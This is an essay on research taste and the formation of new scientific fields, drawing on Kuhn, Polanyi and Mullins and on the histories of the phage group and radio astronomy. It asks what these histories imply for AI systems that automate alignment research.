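# What the formation of new scientific fields reveals about automating research taste

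## What research taste is and how a scientific field forms

Research taste is the judgment of which problems are worth working on, which experiments to run and what the results mean. Scientists have long relied on it without measuring it, but it has become a practical subject because AI systems now do much of the other work of research. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that generate ideas, run experiments and write papers on their own. People still choose the problems, as *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) points out. It is unclear whether an AI system that can solve the problems it is given can also decide which problems to pose. The history of new scientific fields is relevant to that question because the people who start a field cannot take its problems from a textbook.

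### The parts of research taste

Research taste has three parts. Problem choice is deciding what question to ask. Experimental design is deciding what to measure, on what material and against what comparison. Interpretation is deciding what a result means, including whether it is a discovery, an error or unimportant.

The study of electricity in the eighteenth century shows all of them, with different people supplying the problem, the apparatus and the explanation. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, describes it in *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Many early experimenters took attraction and friction to be the basic electrical phenomena and put off the study of conduction. A rival group thought electricity was a fluid that runs through conductors, so they focused on conduction. Researchers who believed in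 the fluid tried to bottle it, and in the early 1740s at least two investigators independently arrived at the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin then set out to explain how the jar worked, and his success became the best argument for his theory.

Researchers can also misinterpret what they see without noticing. When a rubbed glass rod attracts a piece of chaff, the chaff touches the rod and bounces off. Kuhn writes that almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention this, because the bounce looked mechanical. Researchers generally accepted it as electrical repulsion only later.

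Writers on AI define research taste in somewhat different ways. Zhong and colleagues include the choice of literature, problems and methods, but not the interpretation of results. Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, in *Research Taste*, a short entry on the AI Alignment Forum, call it the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) defines it as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact.

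The definition of taste determines what counts as evidence for it. If taste means picking ideas that later have impact, citation counts can be used to train and test a model. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* uses them this way and concludes that AI can learn taste. Trehan and Chopra object that citations reflect author and laboratory visibility, journal prestige and network effects more than research quality. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* replies that the trained model keeps its advantage when the papers being compared match in author and institutional context. This answers part of the objection for established fields, but less of it for a new field, where the community that would cite the work has not yet formed.

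### Paradigms and the period before them

Kuhn used "paradigm" for an achievement that a scientific community accepts as the foundation for its further work, together with the concepts, methods and standards that come with it. The achievement has to be impressive enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches and unfinished enough to leave them plenty to do. His examples include Newton's *Opticks* and Lavoisier's *Chemistry*.

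Kuhn called research within a paradigm normal science and likened it to puzzle-solving. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, someone doing a crossword expects a reasonable chance of finishing it and knows the methods of solution. In normal science, the model achievement, or exemplar, suggests new puzzles and ways of solving them, and is the standard for judging proposed solutions. These functions are close to problem choice, experimental design and interpretation, so a student who trains in a mature field acquires a good deal of research taste while learning the textbook material.

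In a pre-paradigmatic subject, researchers do not yet agree on basic concepts, methods or standards of success. Kuhn's example is the study of light before Newton. One school thought light was particles coming from bodies, another thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and yet another thought the eye itself sent something out. Each school treated the observations its own theory explained best as the central ones. Every author had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and spent as much effort answering other schools as describing nature. Kuhn argues that without a paradigm, all the facts that might bear on a subject seem equally relevant, so researchers collect whatever is easiest to find. For example, seventeenth-century "natural histories" of heat recorded the warmth of dung heaps next to observations that later proved revealing.

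This period usually ends when one school produces a theory that the others cannot match. The theory need not explain everything. Franklin's never fully explained the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies, but electrical researchers could use it to judge which experiments were worth performing, and they could then build special equipment and study selected effects in detail. Specialized journals, societies and a claim to a place in the curriculum tend to appear at about the same time. Researchers who hold on to the old views lose their audience.

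Kuhn said his account of rival schools does not cover fields that form when mature specialties divide and recombine, such as biochemistry. Molecular biology, which drew on physics, genetics and chemistry, looks more like these fields than like the study of electricity before Franklin. The founders of such a field may have no agreed problems, but they can bring standards of careful work from the sciences in which they trained.

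Kuhn held that scientists assess new work by its similarity to exemplars, and that no set of rules can replace this perception of similarity. He did list features that scientists agree a good theory should have (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness), but he thought researchers could reasonably differ over what each one means and how much weight to give it. Critics also attacked this account sharply, taking it to mean that science is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that seeing a family likeness can't be reduced to rules either, and it isn't irrational. A machine that learns from examples doesn't need explicit rules, so their absence doesn't in itself prevent automation. But the machine does need examples that people agree are good, and a pre-paradigmatic subject has too few of them.

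### Tacit knowledge and apprenticeship

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, came to a related view from his experience in the laboratory. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gives the example of riding a bicycle, which a person can do without being able to say how they keep their balance. He thought scientific judgment was a skill of this kind. Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, argues that nobody can fully spell out the methods of scientific inquiry, so they pass from one generation to the next as an art does, from master to apprentice. In a passage that appears in *Tradition and Practical Knowledge*, he even claims that the apprentice picks up rules the master does not consciously know.

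According to Polanyi, scientists look for problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, since either would waste their abilities, and they judge a problem's importance by the standards of their profession. Those standards are plausibility, originality and scientific value, which combines accuracy, importance to the wider system of knowledge and the interest of the subject matter. The standards conflict because plausibility and scientific value encourage conformity, while originality encourages dissent.

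Polanyi's best illustration is a result that physicists ignored. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished Fellow of the Royal Society, published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing surprisingly large amounts of energy to a metal wire. If true, Polanyi thought, this would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists he asked could find no fault with the experiments, yet none believed the result or thought the experiments worth repeating. Polanyi thought they missed nothing by ignoring it. The case shows how much scientists rely on interpretation even when the data are available to everyone. Dismissing results this way can also suppress a real discovery, a risk Polanyi accepted in order to keep out cranks.

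No scientist can judge more than a small part of science. Polanyi explained that common standards still arise because each researcher can judge some neighbouring specialties, and these areas of competence overlap to form a chain across all of science. On this account, research taste belongs partly to a community, so a new field is hard to judge because few people work close enough to it.

Polanyi argued from experience and example, without measurements, but some recent evidence fits his claim that such judgments are hard to state explicitly. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) report that more than one hundred research group leaders in Germany's Max Planck Society helped to rate how interesting they found AI-generated research ideas. Krenn and Champion write that they still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting, even with over four thousand rated ideas.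 A model might be able to predict the ratings anyway, since prediction does not require anyone to state the rule.

### How a group becomes a specialty

Kuhn and Polanyi described what a scientific community shares, but said less about how a few people grow into one. The sociologist Nicholas Mullins proposed four stages in this growth in *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972), a study of the biologists who worked on viruses that infect bacteria.

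- **Paradigm group:** a few established scientists come to see the same problem in a similar new way, and may not even be in contact.
- **Communication network:** pairs and trios of them begin to discuss current work regularly, recruit one another and take on students.
- **Cluster:** the researchers become aware of themselves as a group, gather around key figures at one or a few institutions and develop a culture of their own.
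- **Specialty:** students find posts elsewhere, and institutions take over the regular training and recruitment of newcomers.

Most groups never complete the sequence. According to Mullins, to succeed, a group needs a research programme, a place to train students, someone to organize the work and access to money.

The scheme is more useful for telling how far a field has developed than for explaining why. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, objects that Mullins treats the content of the science as little more than what holds a group together, and that he picks out his groups in hindsight. Harvey also notes that the opening "paradigm" stage doesn't use the word in Kuhn's sense. A loose set of researchers without coordinated problems resembles Kuhn's pre-paradigmatic period more than normal science. The stages therefore describe social growth, and a group could pass through all of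 them while working on the wrong problem.

### Alignment research and the tasks within it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Some of it addresses faults in existing models, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), and some prepares for systems that do not yet exist. Anthropic's *Recommendations for technical AI safety research directions* states the aim as reducing the risk of catastrophes such as mass loss of life or permanent loss of human control. It says a central challenge is finding concrete technical work that researchers can do today, so choosing problems is a large part of the job. One recognized area is scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes as aligning models that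 are smarter than humans.

In empirical alignment research, researchers design and run experiments on AI systems, given some notion of what they are aiming for. In conceptual alignment research, they work out what alignment should mean, how to measure it and which arguments about future systems hold. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) thinks much empirical work looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is less confident about evaluating conceptual work, where the main way to check an answer is for people to think about it.

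Tasks also differ in how their success can be judged. An outcome-gradable task is one whose success a computer can score, for example by checking a proof or running a benchmark, which is a standard test that gives each system a score. A hard-to-supervise task has no clear test of success, and human judgment of it is unreliable. For example, lowering a model's score on a sycophancy benchmark is outcome-gradable, but deciding whether results on that benchmark indicate how a far more capable model would behave is hard to supervise. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner use public benchmarks that already measure several common failures to score automated alignment researchers, meaning AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human direction.

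The distinction matters for research taste because by the time a task has a score, somebody has already chosen the problem and decided what would count as success. The remaining work is mostly experimental design. *Takes on automating alignment* argues that current models do well on long tasks precisely when a metric lets them see their progress. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that because AI methods rely on numerical signals, they draw researchers towards problems that are easy to quantify, an effect it calls the McNamara fallacy. In alignment, this could mean that researchers make steady progress on the faults they measure but don't ask questions that have no measure.

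### Four questions about any new field

The same four questions apply to a 1940s laboratory and a 2026 AI system. Who chose the problem? Who built the instrument, be it a telescope, an experimental organism or software? Who judged the work to be good? How long did it take for its value to become clear?

A researcher with a new instrument may find something important without having chosen the problem especially well, so asking about the instrument helps avoid giving taste too much credit. Kuhn observed that technology has often been vital to the emergence of new sciences, because the crafts supplied facts that casual observation would never have turned up.

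How long a discovery takes to gain acceptance or prove useful affects what a person or a machine can learn from results. By Polanyi's account, quantum theory gained final acceptance eleven years after Max Planck's discovery of 1900. Practical uses can take longer to appear. In January 1945, some forty years after Einstein published his theory of relativity, neither Polanyi nor the philosopher Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for it when asked on a BBC programme. The first atomic bomb exploded within months. Research taste includes persisting through such a wait. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), AI agents are told to adopt a distinct research taste and keep it after a failed experiment. The instruction gives the example of Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on deep learning for years before it won wide recognition. An agent that dropped a direction whenever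 its score fell would have abandoned Hinton's, but agents still need to be able to drop a direction to recover from a bad choice.

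## The phage group and the start of molecular biology

Max Delbrück trained as a theoretical physicist and became the central figure of the phage group, a loose network of researchers who studied heredity in bacteriophages (phages), the viruses that infect bacteria. The group's work in the 1940s is one of the usual starting points for molecular biology, which explains life by the structure and behaviour of its molecules. Members of the group left full accounts of how they chose their problem, and Delbrück's main reason for choosing it turned out to be wrong.

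### Why a physicist chose phage

In 1931 Delbrück spent several months in Copenhagen with Niels Bohr, one of the founders of quantum physics. Bohr taught that some experiments show light as waves and others show it as particles, but that no experiment can show both at once. He suspected that biology had a similar limit. An experimenter could observe how an animal behaves or find out where its molecules are, but perhaps not both. In a 1978 oral history for Caltech, Delbrück recalled finding the idea "intriguing and annoying at the same time" because it was so vague. In August 1932 Bohr gave a lecture called "Light and Life", in which he finally made a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong. Delbrück was in the audience and took it as a challenge to learn some biology.

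That autumn he became theoretical adviser to the physicist Lise Meitner in Berlin. He could also have worked for Wolfgang Pauli in Zurich, and he used to say that he chose Berlin for its biology institutes. In the interviews he admitted that he remembered only what he later said about the choice, not his actual motive. Much of the evidence about how founders choose their problems consists of recollections like this one.

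In Berlin, Delbrück started a private discussion club and brought in the geneticist N. W. Timoféeff-Ressovsky, who was using radiation to cause mutations in fruit flies. In a 1935 paper with K. G. Zimmer, they described genes as unusually stable molecules that change only when they receive a large amount of energy. The paper appeared in a journal that, according to Delbrück, nobody read. He soon decided that radiation was not the best way to study the gene.

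In 1937 Delbrück went to Caltech to learn fruit-fly genetics, but he couldn't get through the papers, in which "every genotype was about a mile long". He missed a seminar on phage because he was on a camping trip, so he went to ask the speaker, Emory Ellis, about it. Ellis was a physical chemist on a cancer fellowship who had read that viruses might play a part in cancer and thought phage, the viruses that infect bacteria, might be the best ones to study. His equipment was an autoclave, an oven, and a few dozen pipettes and petri dishes, and he had isolated his phage from Los Angeles sewage. When he spread phage on a dish covered with bacteria, each particle multiplied overnight and left a clear hole about a millimetre wide, called a plaque. Anyone could count the invisible particles by holding the dish up to the light. Delbrück had not imagined that such simple experiments could be done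 on "something like atoms in biology", and he asked to join.

Phage suited the question Delbrück had brought from physics because it reproduces so simply. A particle consists of roughly equal parts of protein and nucleic acid, and about half an hour after it infects a bacterium, the cell bursts and releases a hundred or more copies. The geneticist H. J. Muller had already suggested in 1922 that phage was the simplest model of the gene, as Hayes (1993) points out in *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*. Macfarlane Burnet and Martin Schlesinger had since done highly original phage research, but Schlesinger died in 1936, Burnet changed fields, and neither left students to carry on. Delbrück got the organism and the technique from Ellis, saw that they fitted his question, and worked with them for over a decade.

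### The one-step growth experiment

Ellis was already getting growth curves when Delbrück arrived. Delbrück contributed the mathematics, and they published a refined version of the experiment in 1939.

The experimenter mixes phage with bacteria, gives the particles a few minutes to attach, then dilutes the mixture so heavily that newly released phage will rarely meet another bacterium. At intervals he spreads samples on dishes of fresh bacteria and counts the plaques. An infected cell that has not yet burst makes one plaque, however many phages it contains, so the count is flat at first. After about twenty minutes the cells begin to burst, and the count climbs to a new plateau. Dividing the final count by the initial one gives the average number of offspring per infected cell.

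In a companion method, the single-burst experiment, they compared the yields of individual bacteria. Delbrück also used the Poisson distribution to work out what share of the particles formed plaques. This distribution gives the probability of a given number of independent rare events when the average number is known.

With these methods, Delbrück could time phage reproduction and count the new phages, using cheap equipment and getting results the next day. Sixteen years later, the electron microscopist Thomas Anderson remembered the early papers as "a little green island of logic" in a literature full of speculation. The curves could not show what happened inside the cell before it burst, and in 1946 Delbrück publicly admitted that he had failed to find out. Between 1949 and 1952, A. H. Doermann, whom Delbrück had recruited at Vanderbilt University, broke infected cells open at different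 times after infection. He found no infectious particles for about the first twelve minutes. After that, their number rose at a steady rate instead of doubling, which suggested that the cell assembles phages from parts.

### The fluctuation test

When phage attacks a culture of bacteria, nearly all of them die, but a few survive and have resistant descendants. Researchers had disagreed about the reason since the 1920s. Félix d'Herelle and others thought contact with phage made some bacteria resistant, while Burnet and others thought a few bacteria had already mutated before the phage arrived. Nobody could check directly which view was right, because the only way to find a resistant bacterium was to expose it to phage.

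Salvador Luria, a refugee from Italy who had been working with Delbrück since 1941, tried to measure how the proportion of resistant bacteria changed as a culture grew, but his results varied wildly from day to day. He later wrote that the explanation came to him at a faculty dance in February 1943, while he watched a colleague lose dime after dime to a slot machine and then hit the jackpot. He realized that the counts should vary this much if resistance came from mutation.

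Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, worked out how the number of bacteria surviving the virus should vary among cultures grown separately from a few cells each. If the virus induces resistance, every bacterium has the same tiny chance of surviving, whatever happens to its relatives, so the number of survivors per culture follows the Poisson distribution. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is then about equal to the mean. If the mean is 10, nearly all the counts should lie between 4 and 16.

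If bacteria mutate at random while the culture is growing, a mutation in the last generation leaves only one or two resistant cells, but one that happens ten generations earlier leaves about a thousand. Each earlier generation has half as many bacteria, and so half as many likely mutations, but each mutation leaves twice as many descendants. On average, then, every generation contributes equally to the final count. In a few dozen real cultures, though, only a handful will have had an early mutation. Those few will hold very large numbers of resistant bacteria while most hold few or none, so the variance will be far larger than the mean.

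Luria first checked his counting method by taking ten samples from a single culture, then took one sample from each of twenty separate cultures.

| Source of samples | Resistant colonies in each sample | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One culture, sampled ten times | 14, 15, 13, 21, 15, 14, 26, 16, 20, 13 | 16.7 | 15 |
| Twenty separate cultures | 1, 0, 3, 0, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 6, 107, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 64, 0, 35 | 11.35 | 694 |

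Luria and Delbrück reported these variances, and they had already subtracted the sampling variance from the figure for the separate cultures. Eleven of the twenty cultures gave no resistant colonies, while three gave 206 of the 227. Early mutations can explain this uneven distribution much more easily than induced resistance can.

The cultures without any resistant bacteria also reveal the mutation rate. The number of resistant bacteria per culture is not Poisson, but the number of mutations is, because mutations occur independently. If *m* is the average number of mutations per culture, the share of cultures with none is

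*p*₀ = e^(−*m*), and so *m* = −ln(*p*₀).

In one experiment Luria tested 87 cultures and found no resistant bacteria in 29 of them, so *p*₀ = 29/87 = 0.33 and the average number of mutations per culture was *m* = 1.10. Each culture had grown to about 240 million bacteria, so the rate was roughly three mutations per billion bacterial divisions. The method works only if the experimenter tests the whole culture, as Luria did here, because a small sample can miss one or two mutants.

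When Luria and Delbrück estimated the mutation rate from the average number of resistant bacteria instead, they got a value about five times higher, because a few jackpot cultures dominate the average. In all but one experiment, the counts also varied more than their theory predicted. They suggested that fast-growing bacteria might mutate more often, which would produce more early mutations. The test was therefore stronger evidence against induced resistance than for the details of their mutation model. They also left open whether other cases of resistance work the same way.

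The experiment needed no new instrument. Luria's advance was to realize that variation he had taken for a technical problem was what he should measure, and to design the experiment around it. He wrote to Delbrück, who replied within two weeks with a full mathematical theory. At the time, many biologists doubted that bacteria had genes, and Hayes credits the paper with the first real evidence that they do.

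### How the group grew

Until 1944 most phage researchers worked on viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so laboratories could rarely compare results. Delbrück then negotiated the "phage treaty", in which the group agreed to concentrate on seven phages (T1 to T7) and one host, strain B of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. This narrowed what they could discover, but they could now build on each other's results.

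In 1945 Delbrück organized a summer course at the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island. It ran every year for 26 years, and he was the main teacher for the first three. According to Blue Skies and Bench Space, the course aimed to send participants home as converts. Applicants to the first course had to pass a test that covered multiplying and dividing large numbers and the properties of exponential functions. Well over 400 people eventually took the course, among them the physicist Leo Szilard. Of about 130 students in the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognized phage workers or bacterial geneticists.

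The course taught a standard of judgment along with the techniques. Delbrück was famous for greeting new results with "I don't believe a word of it", and molecular biologists came to ask themselves, "What will Max think of it?" He copied the group's openness from Bohr's circle, where people told each other what they were doing and did not worry about priority. When his colleagues preferred experimenting to writing, he took them to a marine station and locked them up for three days until everyone had finished a paper. In a new field without textbooks or settled methods, much of the quality control depended on Delbrück's opinion. Hayes says he was often wrong, though always the first to admit it.

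The Rockefeller Foundation paid for much of this. Warren Weaver, a mathematician who took charge of its natural science programme in 1932, wanted to bring the methods of physics and chemistry into biology, and used the name "molecular biology" for this work in 1938. His programme bought biologists expensive instruments such as ultracentrifuges and X-ray equipment. Phage research needed little such equipment, and the Foundation mainly gave Delbrück time. An officer from its Paris office, checking on former fellows, suggested that he study in London. Delbrück said he would rather go to Pasadena, and the officer agreed at once. When the war left him stranded in America, the Foundation paid half his salary at Vanderbilt University on condition that he had half his time free for biology. It also helped fund the fluctuation test.

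Ellis's fellowship was for cancer research, and after a year with Delbrück he had to go back to studying tumours in mice. Delbrück believed the donor had found phage too remote from cancer. The Rockefeller Foundation let a promising researcher change his problem, but Ellis had to give up a very good problem because it did not match his fellowship's stated goal.

The group grew slowly at first. In 1943 its core was Delbrück, Luria and the microbiologist Alfred Hershey, and the first phage meeting, in 1947, drew only eight people. By the early 1950s the annual meetings had moved to Cold Spring Harbor, Delbrück's laboratory at Caltech was training recruits, and members were taking the work to Paris, Geneva and Copenhagen. This growth is close to the sequence that Mullins derived from studying the group, from network to cluster to specialty. Hayes reports that up to 1953 about as many recruits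 came from the physical sciences as from biology. Many of the physicists had probably read *What Is Life?*, a mid-1940s book in which Erwin Schrödinger made Delbrück's model of the gene famous and predicted that living matter would reveal new laws of physics.

### Rival accounts of who founded the field

Members of the phage group wrote much of the early history of molecular biology and placed themselves near its centre. *"Molecular Biology"—Pleonasm or Denotation for a Discipline of Its Own?* (2023) observes that such histories favoured schools that were easy to identify, particularly theoretical physics. It quotes the suspicion that molecular biologists were choosing founders as prestigious as Bohr and Schrödinger for their new science.

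In the main rival account, the credit belongs to researchers who used X-rays to find the shapes of large molecules. X-rays passing through a crystal or fibre scatter in a pattern that researchers can use to work out how the atoms are arranged. William Astbury and J. D. Bernal were applying this method to biological materials in Britain in the 1930s, before Delbrück had seen a plaque. Later that decade, Max Perutz began work on haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, and he needed more than twenty years to solve its structure. John Kendrew, who solved the first protein structure, objected in 1967 that the phage group's book of reminiscences covered only one of the field's two schools.

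According to this account, the phage group studied how hereditary information passes from one generation to the next, but the structural school showed what the information is made of. The strongest evidence for this account is the double helix, the structure of DNA that James Watson and Francis Crick proposed in 1953. They relied on X-ray work by Rosalind Franklin and Maurice Wilkins in London, and Crick was working on protein crystals in Cambridge. But Watson had been Luria's doctoral student and had spent the summer of 1948 with the phage group at Cold Spring Harbor, so the discovery doesn't belong wholly to either school.

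A third candidate for the start of molecular biology is a 1944 paper by Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty. Wyatt (1972), in *When does Information become Knowledge?*, says it was generally accepted as the field's beginning. They had found that DNA from one type of pneumonia bacterium could permanently change the type of another. Delbrück had read a letter by Avery about this work in 1943, and he and Luria visited Avery's laboratory, but they didn't follow up the work.

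The phage group had some good reasons for being slow to appreciate Avery's evidence that genes are made of DNA. The effect seemed confined to one trait in one species, and his preparations might have contained traces of protein, then the favourite candidate for the genetic material. Most scientists also thought DNA was too monotonous to carry complex information. But Luria later said that he and Delbrück did not think in biochemical terms, were "reacting negatively to biochemistry", and didn't much care whether the gene was protein or nucleic acid. In 1952 Hershey and Martha Chase labelled phage DNA with radioactive phosphorus and phage protein with radioactive sulphur, and found that the DNA entered the bacterium while most of the protein stayed outside. Hayes considers this experiment less rigorous than Avery's, yet it persuaded the phage group because it came from a member of the group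 and used a system they trusted. The standards that made the group's work reliable had also made the group slow to appreciate evidence from a neighbouring field.

A single founder is hard to name because each group supplied something the others lacked. The phage group's strongest claim is that it supplied the methods and people of bacterial genetics. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent thought its most important achievement in these years was bringing new standards of experimental design and logic to microbial genetics, which settled disputes that had lasted ten years or more.

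### The paradox that never appeared

When Delbrück shared the 1969 Nobel Prize with Luria and Hershey, Engineering and Science's *Delbrück* reported that he had helped found molecular biology "while looking for a paradox he never discovered". As late as 1949 he told an audience that some features of the living cell, perhaps even replication, might not be reducible to atomic physics. Four years later the double helix explained how a gene could be copied. Each strand can serve as a template for the other, and ordinary chemical bonds hold the two together. Delbrück thought the model was obviously right and told Bohr that it equalled Rutherford's discovery of the atomic nucleus.

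Historians still disagree about exactly what Delbrück had hoped for. McKaughan (2005), in *The influence of Niels Bohr on Max Delbrück*, says that Bohr's influence remains subject to misunderstanding. Bohr's idea gave no instructions for research, so Delbrück had to find an experiment for himself. *Mario Ageno and the status of biophysics* notes that Bohr never turned the idea into a research programme, and that if life is a basic fact, as he proposed, it is hard to see how physics could explain it.

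His judgment was better in some areas than in others. While he was advising Meitner in Berlin, she and Otto Hahn were bombarding uranium with neutrons and getting far more products than expected. He explained the extra ones as variants of new heavy elements and missed nuclear fission, which he later called "immensely stupid of me". In the early 1950s he tried to repeat his success with phage by choosing another simple organism, the fungus *Phycomyces*, to study how living things sense light. He again built a group and ran summer workshops, which more than a hundred people attended. Nearly thirty years later the work had produced no major breakthrough, but neither had research on the senses in other organisms. Some colleagues thought he should have worked out the fungus's genetics and biochemistry first.

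A reviewer who judged Delbrück's phage project in 1938 by the reasons behind it would have had good cause to reject it, because Delbrück was looking for a limit to physics that does not exist. The project succeeded because his search required the simplest thing that reproduces and measurements exact enough to expose a contradiction, which were also the right conditions for finding an ordinary chemical explanation.

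## Radio astronomy, a field that began with an instrument

In the early 1930s Karl Jansky, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, discovered radio waves coming from the Milky Way. He had no training in astronomy and was looking for the source of static on the company's transatlantic radio links. Unlike Delbrück, who brought a question from physics and searched for an organism that suited it, radio astronomers mostly started with an instrument and found their questions by using it. A field took more than a decade to form around Jansky's discovery.

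### Jansky and Reber

Jansky built an antenna that received waves about 15 metres long and rotated once every 20 minutes. Cohen (2010), in *Cosmic Noise*, dates his first record of the cosmic signal to August 1931. That winter the noise peaked whenever the antenna pointed towards the Sun, so Jansky suspected the Sun was the source. Other work then kept him from his data for nearly a year. When he returned to it, the Sun had moved relative to the stars, but the noise still came from the same direction among them. A star returns to the same position in the sky every 23 hours and 56 minutes, four minutes less than a solar day. A signal that follows this schedule, called sidereal time, probably comes from beyond the solar system.

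Kellermann (2025) points out in *The 59th Karl Jansky Lecture* how lucky Jansky was. At a longer wavelength, the charged upper layer of the atmosphere would have blocked the signal, and at a shorter one the signal would have been too weak for his equipment. He also happened to be observing when the Sun was quiet.

The New York Times put the discovery on its front page, and Jansky described it on national radio. His employer, Bell Labs, was less excited, because it was laying off staff in the middle of the Great Depression and the discovery had no use in building telephones. Jansky spent most of the rest of his career on telephone and defence work.

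For the next decade only one person seriously followed up the discovery. Grote Reber, a 25-year-old radio engineer, spent the summer of 1937 building a dish 32 feet across in his backyard in Wheaton, Illinois, and paid for it himself. He worked in Chicago by day and observed until midnight.

Reber expected the noise to come from hot gas. The intensity of such radiation rises with the square of the frequency, so the signal should have been over 400 times stronger at 3,300 MHz than at 160 MHz. He therefore started at 3,300 MHz, the highest frequency he could manage. He detected nothing there, or at 910 MHz after rebuilding the receiver. At 160 MHz he picked up the noise, about 100 times weaker than he had expected, and realized that it was not heat radiation. Physicists took more than another decade to explain it as radiation from extremely fast electrons in weak magnetic fields. Reber chose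 the wrong frequency twice by following a sensible theory, but he could recover because he built and ran the equipment himself.

### Radar engineers become astronomers

In February 1942 strong interference hit British radar, and the authorities feared a new German jamming device. J. Stanley Hey, a civilian working for the military, noticed that the interference came only in the daytime. He learned from the Royal Observatory that the Sun had been unusually active and correctly concluded that it was the source. His report stayed secret until 1946, so Reber, who had found the same thing by accident, published first.

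Many physicists and engineers also learned to build sensitive receivers during the war, which left behind surplus radar equipment. Radar scientists led a surge of work at Cambridge, Manchester and Sydney, according to *Extragalactic Radio Continuum Surveys and the Transformation of Radio Astronomy* (2017). *Radio Astronomy transformed* (2013) names several future leaders from a single British radar establishment, including Martin Ryle and Antony Hewish of Cambridge, Bernard Lovell of Manchester and John Bolton of Sydney.

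These people had skills before they had research problems to apply them to. The Sydney laboratory tried several kinds of peacetime research, including particle accelerators and a digital computer. Bernard Mills, an engineer there, had worked on an X-ray tube before he joined the radio astronomers in 1948. *Bernard Yarnton Mills 1920-2011* (Frater, Goss and Wendt, 2013) describes how his group leader offered him a choice between looking for a radio signal that a theorist had predicted from hydrogen and studying the compact radio sources that Bolton had been finding and nobody could explain. Mills chose the compact sources. He later wrote that he would "no doubt" have chosen hydrogen if he had been a trained astronomer.

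The phage researchers had agreed to share their materials and methods, but the radio groups were more secretive. Mills heard rumors that Cambridge had a revolutionary new receiving technique, but no details except that it probably modulated the signal. He worked out his own version, which turned out to be essentially the same. In 1952 Cambridge, Manchester and Sydney all measured the sizes of the brightest sources for the same conference. Mills rushed to finish and skipped a range of aerial spacings that would have shown him that one source, Cygnus A, is double, so the Manchester group discovered this instead.

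Rivalry also affected which instruments the groups built. When Manchester announced a giant dish in 1951, Edward Bowen, head of the Sydney laboratory, feared that it would, in the words of *An Australian Icon* (2012), "scoop the pool of discoveries". Sydney had relied on small teams with ingenious, cheap aerials. Bowen now put the laboratory's money into its own giant dish, and Mills left for a university that would pay for the kind of telescope he wanted.

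Radio astronomers depended on optical astronomers to identify what they had found, because a radio signal alone did not give a source's distance. In 1949 Mills and a colleague matched the radio source Cygnus A to a faint smudge on a photograph. Rudolph Minkowski, an optical astronomer, rejected the match because their position for the source was not accurate enough. After astronomers at Cambridge measured a better position, he and Walter Baade confirmed the match in 1954. The smudge was a distant galaxy, which suggested that weaker radio sources might lie beyond the reach of any optical telescope. Kellermann says astronomers had more or less ignored the radio work until then.

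Expertise in the older field could also delay a discovery. Around 1960 Bolton suggested that 3C 48, a radio source that looked like a star, was really a distant galaxy whose light had shifted in wavelength by 37%. Jesse Greenstein, a leading expert on spectra, told Bolton that as a radio astronomer he did not understand spectra. Two years later Maarten Schmidt recognized a similar shift in another source, and Greenstein had to withdraw a long paper explaining 3C 48 as a star. These objects became known as quasars. Greenstein later told Kellermann he had been "afraid to go out on a limb".

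### The error in the Cambridge catalogue

In 1955 Ryle's group published the 2C survey, a catalogue of 1,936 radio sources, and used it to argue that the universe had changed over time. They were arguing against the steady-state theory of Fred Hoyle and others, which held that the universe looks much the same at every age.

The argument relied on counting sources. Suppose that sources of equal power fill space evenly. The strength *S* of the signal from each one falls with the square of its distance *r*, so the faintest sources that a telescope can detect lie at a distance proportional to *S*^(−1/2). The number of sources within that distance grows with the volume, *r*³, so the number *N* brighter than *S* is

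*N* ∝ *S*^(−3/2).

On a graph of log *N* against log *S*, this is a line with a slope of −1.5. Mixing sources of different power does not change the slope, and in a steady-state universe the expansion of space makes it shallower. A steeper slope means there are more faint sources than a steady-state universe would have. Signals from faint sources have travelled for longer, so the excess means that sources used to be more common or more powerful. Ryle measured a slope of about −3.

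Hoyle wrote to Mills to ask whether the data were sound. Mills and Bruce Slee were surveying the southern sky with a new telescope, the Mills Cross, which had two 450-metre lines of aerials set at right angles. Each line received signals from a narrow strip of sky, and the electronics kept only those from the patch where the strips crossed. The Cambridge instrument received signals from a much less well-defined area, so several weak sources could blend into what looked like a single stronger one, a problem called confusion. Because weak sources are so numerous, these false sources were concentrated at the faint end of the catalogue and made the slope too steep. *Resolving the Radio Source Background* (2012) says Mills and Slee showed that the great majority of the 2C sources were "confusion bumps".

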